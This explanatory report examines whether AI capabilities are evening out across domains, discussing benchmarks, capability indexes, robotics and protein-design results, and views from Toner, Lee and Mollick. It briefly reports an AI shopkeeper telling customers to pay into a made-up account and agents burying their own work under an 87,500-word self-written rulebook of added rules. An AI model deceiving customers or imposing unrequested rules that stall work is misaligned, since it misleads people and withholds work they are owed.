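# Whether AI capabilities are becoming more even or more uneven across domains

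## What a capability profile is, and what it would mean for it to even out

AI systems are much better at some kinds of task than at others. A large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions and carry out work, may solve a hard physics problem and then fail at something a small child can do. Helen Toner said in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that a year earlier some of the best models could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

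A model's capability profile is its level of performance in each of a set of domains, such as mathematics, coding and reading images. Unevenness in a profile is usually called jaggedness. Models have improved greatly since 2020, but people disagree about whether their profiles have become more even. Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "converging" to mean several different things.

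### Where the idea comes from

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over many millions of years, so they feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and may not be all that hard in itself. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software could not pick out each cat in a photograph as well as a person does until the 2010s.

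The paradox is weakly supported as a law. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested it, and that it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on but cannot predict which ones will turn out to be hard. The point about prediction seems right, because many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, and the anecdotes behind the paradox tend to leave these out. For this report, it is enough that the anecdotes show human difficulty to be an unreliable guide to machine difficulty.

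GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, had a profile that no one would have expected from Moravec's examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) showed people short news articles, some by journalists and some by GPT-3, and the readers told them apart 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The model scored 65% on the word analogies that American college applicants used to face, against an average of 57% for the applicants. Given worked examples of arithmetic, it got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit ones. It got 29% of two-digit multiplications right. It could almost never recover a word from its reversed letters. Brown and colleagues think the likely reason is that the model takes in text in chunks that are often most of a word long, so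 it has no direct access to the letters. Machines had mastered multiplication in the 1950s, so GPT-3's weakness at it shows that a profile belongs to a particular kind of system and not to machines in general.

The phrase "jagged frontier" dates from 2023, when Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues reported a field experiment with the Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They described the limit of what AI can do as a jagged line and noted that tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. *Organization Science* published the study in 2026 (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026).

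The experiment involved 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consulting staff below management level. In one group, 385 consultants worked through up to 18 tasks in developing and launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market, and drafting a press release. The other 373 had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. Within each group, consultants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short course on how to prompt it.

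On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, worked 25.1% faster, and received scores about 32% higher from human graders. On the brand problem, consultants did worse with GPT-4. Without AI, 84.5% picked the right brand, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the course, an average drop of 19 percentage points. Graders who did not know the correct answer still found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

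The researchers designed one set of tasks to suit GPT-4 and the other to trip it up. In the second set, the spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained a detail that changed the answer. The experiment therefore shows that in 2023 some tasks fell inside GPT-4's capability frontier and others outside it, and that skilled people could not tell which were which. It cannot show how uneven GPT-4's capabilities were overall, because that would require a representative sample of tasks, and because it measured people working with the model, not the model alone.

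### What a score measures

Most evidence about profiles comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Comparing a model's scores on a coding benchmark and a vision benchmark does not show its profile, for several reasons.

A capability profile depends on the choice of tasks. A score of 80% on school arithmetic and 20% on research mathematics reflects the difficulty of the two tests at least as much as the model. As *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) puts it, such scores "are a function of the benchmark and the AI system". Some benchmark designers keep only the questions that the best models of the day get wrong, so the first scores on those benchmarks are low by design. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*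 (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) cites HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples.

Benchmarks also differ in where their scales effectively start and end. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and that mistakes in a benchmark can keep even an excellent model below 100%. Between those ends, a point does not represent a fixed amount of capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems on which a gain of 20 points means 60 more problems solved. The same gain could come from a broad advance in mathematical skill or from a single trick that happened to unlock 60 similar problems.

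Even with perfect tests, a profile would still need a list of domains and a standard of comparison. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose an index that reduces a profile to one number. They consider building the list of domains from human cognitive abilities, practical skills, or the ways people actually use AI. A short list can hide spikes and dips, but a long one, such as a European catalogue of about 14,000 occupational skills, is too large to take in. They define jaggedness as departure from the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so a model that matches this pattern counts as smooth even if its raw results are uneven. The same model can therefore look more or less jagged depending on whether it is compared with average adults or with experts. The result also depends on whether the model has tools, since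 a calculator would have removed GPT-3's trouble with long sums.

### Putting domains on one scale

Researchers have a few standard ways around these problems, and each brings its own assumptions.

Log-odds are the simplest. They replace a success rate p with the logarithm of p/(1−p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. This stretches both ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4, because it cuts the failure rate from 10% to 1%.

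Rescaling doesn't help once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined. Researchers then introduce harder tests. Because of this benchmark turnover, a "coding score" from 2021 and one from 2026 usually come from different tests.

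The time horizon expresses capability as a length of time instead of a percentage. Kwa and colleagues, at the evaluation group METR, timed skilled people on software tasks, fitted a curve to each model's success rate against those times, and estimated from it the task length at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. Task length means how long the work takes a person, not how long the AI runs. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes.

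A general factor is the single statistical dimension that best accounts for scores rising and falling together. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human test results in 1904, and models show a similar pattern, since those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI uses this to build its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which gives each model one number fitted to its scores on many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues set out the method behind it:

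score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. In log-odds the curve becomes a straight line, α(C − D), which is one reason log-odds are so common in this subject. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, but they use one because it is simple and predicts most scores fairly well.

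### Four meanings of "converging"

When people say that AI capabilities are converging, they may mean that a single model's abilities in different domains, such as coding, writing and vision, are becoming more equal. This is the most common meaning and the closest to the idea of a capability profile.

The claim may instead concern questions within one domain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This kind of unevenness, whether across questions that people find equally hard or across rewordings of a single question, is called item-level inconsistency.

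Or the claim may be about developers. If models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic end up with the same strengths and weaknesses, the companies have converged, but their shared profile could still be as uneven as before.

A capability profile may also be about occupations. A job bundles many tasks, and how useful AI is depends on the mix. Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that the gains will be limited where each bundle mixes tasks AI does superbly with tasks it does badly, and nobody can easily separate them.

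These can move in opposite directions. The table shows invented scores for two models from rival developers, on the generous assumption that a point means the same thing in every row.

| Domain | Model A, year 1 | Model A, year 2 | Model B, year 1 | Model B, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 80 | 40 | 78 |
| Writing | 50 | 90 | 30 | 92 |
| Reading images | 30 | 50 | 10 | 48 |

The gap between the best and worst domains has grown from 30 points to 40 within Model A and from 30 to 44 within Model B. Yet the two developers have gone from 20 points apart in every domain to 2. Suppose two jobs use Model A. One is entirely coding, and the other, writing captions for pictures, is split evenly between writing and reading images. Model A's average score rises from 60 to 80 for the programmer's work and from 40 to 70 for the caption writer's, so the gap between the occupations halves.

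The table doesn't show how results varied from question to question. For example, Model A might have had a 60% chance of solving each coding problem in year 1, but in year 2 always solved the same 80% of problems and never solved the rest. Its average would be higher, but its results within coding would be far more uneven.

### Levels and rates

Level spread is the gap between the strongest and weakest domains at one moment, on a stated scale. Rate spread is how much the speed of improvement differs between domains over a stated period. Convergence means that level spread falls over time, and divergence means that it rises. Neither term means much unless the speaker names the scale and the set of domains.

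Unequal rates of improvement do not prove divergence, though people often take them as proof. Their effect on a gap depends on whether the faster domain started ahead or behind. Model A's writing improved by 40 points, twice as much as its coding or image reading. Writing started behind coding and overtook it, but it started ahead of image reading and doubled its lead. Coding and image reading improved at the same rate and stayed 30 points apart.

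Because time horizons grow by doubling, whether the gap between two domains is widening can also depend on how it is measured. Suppose a model's horizon is 100 minutes in one domain and one minute in another, and both double every six months. (A hundredfold gap is plausible, since METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.) Six months later the horizons are 200 minutes and two, so the ratio is the same but the difference in minutes has doubled. A third measure is the lag, the time between the frontier reaching a given standard in one domain and reaching a comparable standard in another. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, so the lag here is about 40 months. If both domains sped up to a doubling every three months, the lag would fall towards 20 months, even though the ratio stayed at a hundred and the difference in minutes kept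 growing.

### Three views

One view is that a single general ability underlies most of what models do, so improving it improves every domain and the weak ones catch up. Another is that domains advance separately and will stay uneven, because many have a domain bottleneck, an obstacle that general progress does not remove, such as missing data or feedback. The third is that the question has no answer until someone chooses how to measure unevenness, since the same results can show convergence on one scale and divergence on another.

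## The view that one general ability lifts every domain

OpenAI trained GPT-3 as a single network on a huge amount of text, a stage that developers call pretraining, so what it learned about arithmetic and about news articles was stored in the same parameters. People who expect capabilities to even out across domains reason that a network that has learned to follow an argument or keep track of quantities can use that skill wherever it comes up, so improving the skill should help in every domain that needs it.

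Scale is one way to improve general ability. A larger network trained on more data gets better at predicting text of every kind, and the developer does not have to choose in advance which subjects will benefit. Another way is to train models to reason through a problem in steps before answering, which developers have done since 2024. Much of this practice is in mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, but breaking up a task, testing a guess and going back after a mistake are useful in law and biology too.

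Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew this expectation as a single line in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Toner, who disputes the expectation, describes the line as rising with computing power from GPT-2, labelled as a preschooler, through GPT-3 as an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 as a smart high-school student, then continuing straight to an automated AI researcher. No schoolchild has a mix of strengths and weaknesses like GPT-3's, but someone who believes in the line can reply that it shows the general level of ability, and that weaker areas will catch up as that level rises.

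### Fitting one number to many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index expresses the idea of a single ability as a formula that researchers can fit to data. Ho and colleagues model a score as σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model has the same capability C on every benchmark, while each benchmark has its own difficulty D and slope α. A model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3. A steep slope means that the tasks in a benchmark are all about equally hard, so a small gain in capability takes models from failing most tasks to passing most. Epoch AI expects benchmarks like this to saturate quickly.

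Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced about five times as many scores, but the missing ones matter less because benchmarks that share models can be linked.

Suppose three tests all have a slope of 1. Model P scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it two units above that test's difficulty, and 50% on the middle test, which puts it level with that one. The middle test is therefore two units harder than the easy test. Model Q scores 88% on the middle test and 50% on the hard test, so the hard test is two units harder than the middle one. This puts the easy and hard tests four units apart, although no model took both. The equation also predicts that P would score 12% on the hard test and Q would score 98% on the easy one.

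With real data, the slopes are also unknown, and the scores never agree this neatly. Ho and colleagues fit all the numbers together by minimizing the squared errors in the predicted scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every C and D changes no prediction, because only the difference between them counts. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A score of 140 is meaningful only in relation to other scores, but a ten-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

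### What a good fit shows

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a fit that gives each model a single capability number accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models. Ho and colleagues did not use METR's time horizons in the fit, but the capability number still accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

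Some of this agreement would appear even without a general ability. The models span several years, and newer ones are better at nearly everything, so any two skills that both improved over the period will look like a single ability. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The prediction errors also follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves working out where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models did the reverse.

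A more basic problem is that even a perfect fit would not show that domains are evening out. If models are bad at reading images, the fit simply gives image benchmarks a high difficulty. If they are also slow to improve at it, the fit gives those benchmarks a shallow slope. Here is an invented case in which one number predicts every score exactly:

| Capability C | Text test (D = 1, α = 2) | Image test (D = 2, α = 0.5) | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
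|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 38 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 98% | 62% | 36 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 73% | 27 | 5.0 |

Scores in the two domains rise together with the same underlying ability, but the gap between them widens steadily in log-odds. In percentage points the gap narrows, mainly because the text score is close to its maximum. A general factor therefore implies that domains improve together, but whether they become more equal depends on how steeply each domain's score rises with that factor.

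Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software don't settle this either, because Epoch AI scales each to the same level as the general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. These scores show that the model is relatively strong at mathematics compared with other models, but not that AI in general is better at mathematics than at software.

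### General models on specialists' ground

If ability is general, it should also appear in domains where narrow tools used to be far ahead, such as protein design. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and researchers usually design new ones with specialised models such as RFdiffusion. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design both shapes and sequences by reasoning and writing code.

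In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that RFdiffusion's original paper reported 19%. The two systems were never tested side by side. In a second experiment, GPT-6 models redesigned the sequences of the loops that small antibodies use to grip their target, and 128 of 182 versions bound.

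The results on computer tests were stronger but uneven. On MotifBench, which asks for a protein built around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. According to oaoage's Japanese summary, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), GPT-6.2 scored 93% at fitting small molecules into proteins, where the specialised DiffDock-L scored 50%, but the GPT-6 models were weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence. General models have clearly reached the specialists' range here, but their performance varies sharply between tasks.

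Robots are a harder case for the view, because Moravec expected machines to struggle with physical skill. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

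Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model did badly at loading a dishwasher, with five dishes in the rack after 90 episodes, and none ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Results were similarly uneven in a separate test, RoboColiseum. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general models beat dedicated robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all trailed it at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it clumsily until the testers told it to hold the handles.

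How much of the robot's skill comes from the language model also depends on how the two are connected. In Anthropic's own tests, models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that someone had already trained. This limits the claim that general ability covers movement, but it also suggests that a general model does not have to master a specialist skill if it can operate a specialist tool. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* argues that AI agents can already be given access to any digital tool and may soon be able to use any robot, though slow responses and poor reliability still get in the way.

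### Did developers simply train on everything?

Developers' broad efforts could also explain these successes. They train models on nearly everything they can get, including biology papers and robotics code, and they work on many domains at once. A model could improve everywhere without any skill carrying over from one domain to another. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where benchmarks rise together because of a shared ability, from a "contingent" one, where they rise together because developers work to improve all of them.

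The laboratory results rule out the simplest version of this, in which the model just repeats answers it has seen, because the proteins were newly designed and their binding was tested directly. But drug companies have studied some of the targets for years, so the model may have read a great deal about what binds to them. OpenAI also concedes that memorisation may have affected some of its benchmark results. Testing the humanoid in new rooms rules out memorised scenes, but not earlier training on similar control problems. Neither study compared two models that differed only in whether their training data included the domain, which would be a cleaner test.

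Someone who expects AI capabilities to become more even could accept the objection and still keep part of that view. If one network can learn every domain without getting worse at the others, developers can improve the weak domains one by one. But that person would have to give up hope of progress in domains that lack training data, which may well be the slowest to improve.

### Automated research as a repair crew

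The argument from automated AI research is meant to deal with that problem. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reasoning about the results, and models are already good at much of this. Once they can do the whole job, a company can run many copies and assign some to the tasks that models still do badly. These automated researchers could gather missing data, build practice environments or invent a training method that needs fewer examples. Toner regards this as a standard reason to expect jaggedness to go away. She doubts the conclusion but does not call it obviously wrong.

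The argument would hold without a general ability, even for a very uneven model, if the model was good at AI research and its weak domains were held back by a lack of research effort. The second condition is plausible where a training method is missing, but less so where progress depends on waiting years to see whether a business strategy worked, because a thousand extra researchers would have to wait just as long.

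There is some evidence that research effort matters a great deal for the general level of capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models have gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. With training compute held fixed, better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year, although the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5. Automating the work behind those algorithms could therefore make the whole index rise faster, but the weakest domains would not necessarily gain the most.

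Ho and colleagues also checked whether the pace of progress had changed, and found that capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Reasoning models probably explain part of the increase, although the first of them arrived several months after April 2024. The method is more useful for flagging a possible acceleration than for proving one, because in simulations where the pace had not changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

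### A constant lag or a shrinking one

Belief in a general ability does not by itself imply that weak domains catch up. Suppose capability rises by v units a year, and a strong domain (1) and a weak one (2) each have their own difficulty and slope. The weak domain then reaches a given success rate later than the strong one by

lag = [(D₂ − D₁) + L(1/α₂ − 1/α₁)] / v

where L is the log-odds of that success rate. At a success rate of 50%, L is zero and only the difficulties matter. If they are 1.1 units apart and capability rises by 0.55 a year, the lag is two years.

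The lag stays at two years as the standard rises only if capability grows at a steady pace and both domains respond to it equally (α₁ = α₂). The weak domain then follows two years behind the strong one, and the gap between them in log-odds stays constant. If the weak domain's slope is half as steep, say 1 against 2, the lag at a 90% success rate is four years, so a single general ability can also produce a growing lag.

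For the lag to shrink, either capability must accelerate or the weak domain must respond more steeply than the strong one. Capability would accelerate if automated research worked, and doubling its growth rate, v, would halve the lag. The weak domain might respond more steeply if developers have turned their attention to it.

Robotics offers some early support for a shrinking lag. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures robot-control systems by their odds of beating an older one called π0. The best system's odds grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026, then more than ninefold in the next three months. On precision tasks, the odds did not measurably improve during that year, then rose 21-fold. A steadily growing general ability would not produce that pattern. General models seem to have overtaken the dedicated systems, since language models now hold the top two places.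 If so, robotics has only just begun to improve at the general models' pace, and three months is too short to tell whether it will keep gaining on domains such as coding.

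## The view that domains advance separately and stay uneven

Some people think that many domains have their own obstacles, which a more capable model doesn't automatically overcome. Toner argued this in her October 2025 talk and named four features that slow AI progress in a domain: answers that are hard to check, background information that is hard to put into a prompt, people who want the AI to fail, and physical work.

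### Answers that a program can check

After pretraining, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. This is simplest when a program can check the answers. For example, the model might make many attempts at writing a piece of software, and a program would score each attempt by running it on a set of tests. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely.

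Checking has to be fast and use few resources, because a model may need an enormous number of attempts. It also has to be accurate, or the model will learn to produce wrong answers that pass the check. The problems must be the right difficulty, since a model that always fails has no successes to learn from.

Code and mathematics suit this method unusually well. A computer can run a program in seconds, and it can verify a mathematical proof written in Lean, a language made for the purpose. Toner credits checkable rewards with the rapid progress in both fields, including gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

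Business strategy is one of her contrasting examples, where the results can take years to arrive and may be due to luck or a competitor's mistake. Choosing summer camps for two children takes much less intellect, but a good choice depends on dates, reviews and where their friends are going, and it is hard to write a program that scores the plan.

### Information, adversaries and physical work

A model also needs to know the situation it works in. A codebase is already text, so a programmer can give it to the model. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages her research centre's finances at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward web portals, know which guidance is out of date, and stay on good terms with the people who can approve an exception. A model could be clever enough for the job and still lack most of this information. Toner expects that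 a system built for Georgetown would have to be rebuilt for the next university.

AI progress is slower in domains with adversaries because good average performance is not enough there. A scientist using AI for research wants it to succeed, but an attacker will search for an input that makes it fail, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. Toner says models are getting harder to trick, but she expects military uses and services open to the public to remain more difficult than uses where everyone involved wants the AI to succeed.

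Physical work is an obstacle to automation even in jobs that seem purely mental. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his experiments, finds that they don't quite work, and builds others. An older colleague could advise him by video call, which would count as "cognitive" work by the usual definition, but the advice draws on decades of handling equipment. Some materials research is much easier to automate because machines can already mix powders and liquids and measure the results.

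The four features affect models differently. Poor feedback slows a model's learning of a skill, while missing information and adversaries mostly make the model less useful once it has the skill. A more capable model might therefore get some of the missing information itself by opening the portals and emailing people.

Toner thinks lasting unevenness is compatible with severe disruption in the near future, and with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all tasks. She compares AI progress to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box, where the temperature eventually evens out but hot and cold swirls remain for a long time. She thinks the order in which AI abilities arrive could decide who gains power and who loses it. She also argues that people who want AI to help defend against cyberattacks or engineered diseases should work on those abilities now, in case they are slow to develop.

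### The gap between simulation and reality

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, applies a similar argument to whole training environments. Robotics engineers speak of a "sim-to-real gap" when a robot learns something in simulation that fails in the real world. Walking, however, is easy to simulate because the floor stays still. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, where it got years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment.

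Hammering a nail is harder to learn in simulation, because the simulation has to get the forces and friction between hand and hammer right. If it is slightly off, the robot can learn a technique that works only in the simulation. Ropes and half-full wine glasses are even harder to simulate, and people are harder still. Without a good simulation, a company must pay people to demonstrate the task, or deploy a robot that works badly and let it learn from its mistakes. Both are much slower and more expensive than training in simulation.

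Lee thinks this also explains the pattern outside robotics. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself, and those skills carried over to games against people because the rules were the same. Programming languages have exact rules too, so a model that learns to code in a training environment can code outside it. Lee expects office work to change more slowly because most of it involves dealing with other people.

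Some evidence suggests that people are hard to simulate. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* on a study in which "digital twins", AI imitations of particular individuals, did not yet reproduce those individuals' views. A sales model trained on simulated customers like these might learn to persuade them better than it persuades real customers.

Lee's argument also applies to the test in which language models controlled a humanoid robot, because Artificial Analysis ran it in simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra's success there does not show how well it would control a real body.

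However, Lee argues more convincingly that a good simulation is enough for fast progress than that it is necessary. GPT-3 learned to write convincing news articles from existing text, without simulated readers. His argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of why mathematics and code pulled ahead than as a reason to think other domains must stay behind.

### A theory of uneven training

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) try to express this view mathematically. Their paper is purely theoretical. They treat training as a limited budget of changes to a model's parameters and examine which domains benefit from those changes.

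At each step, training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the model's error fastest. This is the opposite of the gradient, g. Let Cᵢ be performance in domain i, and ∇Cᵢ the direction that would improve it fastest. The domain's share of "optimization energy" at that step is

Eᵢ = |⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨∇Cⱼ, g⟩|

The angle brackets denote a number that is zero when two directions are at right angles and grows as they line up. The shares always add up to 1. A domain's total energy Wᵢ is the sum of its shares over all of training, weighted by the size of each step. These totals add up to the budget, so when the budget is fixed, more energy for one domain means less for the others. Training for longer increases the budget, so every domain can still improve.

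Shu and Wei define jaggedness, J, as the variance of the domains' gains. If Gᵢ is the gain in domain i, Ḡ is the average gain and m is the number of domains, then

J = (1/m) Σᵢ (Gᵢ − Ḡ)²

Their main theorem gives a lower bound:

J ≥ α² × Var(W) − K

Here Var(W) is the variance of the energy totals, α is the smallest improvement that a unit of energy can produce in a domain, and K is an error term that is small when the training steps are small. The theorem is meant to show that if energy is divided unequally enough, the gains must also be unequal.

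The theorem assumes that performance changes smoothly, that training does not reduce performance in any domain, and that the gain from a unit of energy stays between α and some upper limit β. But the proof works only if that gain is constant (α = β). Suppose coding receives two units of energy and gains one point from each, while vision receives one unit and gains two points from it. Both domains gain two points, so J is zero, but the theorem requires it to be at least 0.25, leaving aside K.

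Even when α equals β, the theorem is nearly circular if no domain gets worse. A domain's share of energy is then just its share of the total improvement at that step, so the theorem mostly derives uneven overall improvement from uneven improvement at each step. J also measures how much domains differ in their rate of improvement, not in their level of capability. If a weak domain rises from 30 to 70 while a strong one rises from 60 to 70, J is 225, although the two domains end up equal.

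The theory is more useful for working out when training for one domain helps another. Shu and Wei use a coupling coefficient, κ, which is 1 when exactly the same parameter changes improve both domains, 0 when the changes are unrelated, and negative when improving one domain damages the other. The table applies their formula to an invented case where a developer puts 90% of the training effort into coding and 10% into vision, and the two domains respond equally well to effort.

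| Coupling κ | Gain in coding | Gain in vision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap between the gains is 0.8 × (1 − κ), so shared structure cancels the trade-off completely only when κ is 1. When κ is 0.5, vision benefits a lot from the work on coding but still gains much less than coding does. People who expect one general ability to lift every domain about equally are in effect assuming that κ is close to 1 for most pairs of domains. Shu and Wei do not measure κ, but they predict that a larger model trained on the same narrow objective would improve broadly and remain uneven, a prediction researchers could test.

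### "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who helped run the experiment with the Boston Consulting Group, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), or "Jagged AGI". He takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs.

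Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this, and Fable wrote six games that worked the first time. He also asked it to launch a business. Fable considered 22 ideas and designed a service that would use the public agendas of 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before the projects went out to bid. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of his MBA students had produced it.

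Toner's talk described an earlier Claude model that did much worse when it ran a small shop at Anthropic. It sometimes told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up their cost. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Mollick stopped his experiment before Fable had to run the business.

Mollick thinks that jaggedness now shows up in taste and judgement rather than in simple errors or hallucinations (made-up facts). He asked Fable for a website recreating a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but didn't catch any of them itself.

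A larger project went wrong in a similar way. Fable directed teams of AI agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, according to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of Mollick's tests. Mollick then told Fable to stop building and polish what it had. The agents wrote themselves a rulebook, added a rule for each problem, and never removed one. After 12 days the rulebook had 87,500 words, and getting a new world approved took about a day. A research paper grew to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis. The project's many AI critics found and patched faults, but none considered whether the whole thing had become too long or too dull.

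These weaknesses are harder to describe than old ones such as wrong sums, because whether they count as failures depends on what the user wanted. A dull website is a failure only if the user wanted a lively one. Mollick admits that he sometimes could not tell whether the model had poor taste or he had given it poor instructions. His examples also come only from tasks he chose and tried himself, so they show that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

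The gaps are in work that no program can easily check, as Toner's argument predicts. Mollick's earlier essay *The Shape of AI* emphasised a different obstacle, that language models do not permanently learn from new tasks. The rulebook partly substituted for that kind of memory, but poorly, because it took up much of the text an agent can read at once.

### Staying uneven or becoming more uneven

These arguments give much better support to the claim that unevenness will persist than to the claim that it will grow. An obstacle can keep a domain behind for as long as the obstacle lasts. But the gap widens only if the leading domain also improves faster than the one behind it, on whatever scale people use to measure the gap.

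GPT-3 was weak at arithmetic, so when models began to improve quickly at mathematics, the early gains corrected a weakness. Mathematics later became one of their greatest strengths. Fast progress in mathematics could therefore have made models' capabilities more even at first and less even afterwards.

Toner makes only the weak claim. Mollick's observations are compatible with it too, because every domain can improve while the weak ones stay behind. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026), he wrote that an earlier Fable model seemed to show "general improvement across the board on every task". The strong claim would be easier to defend if some abilities were getting worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, thinks this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. He found it intelligent but less useful in many ways than what came before, though this is one reviewer's opinion of one model.

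### Can developers build the missing feedback?

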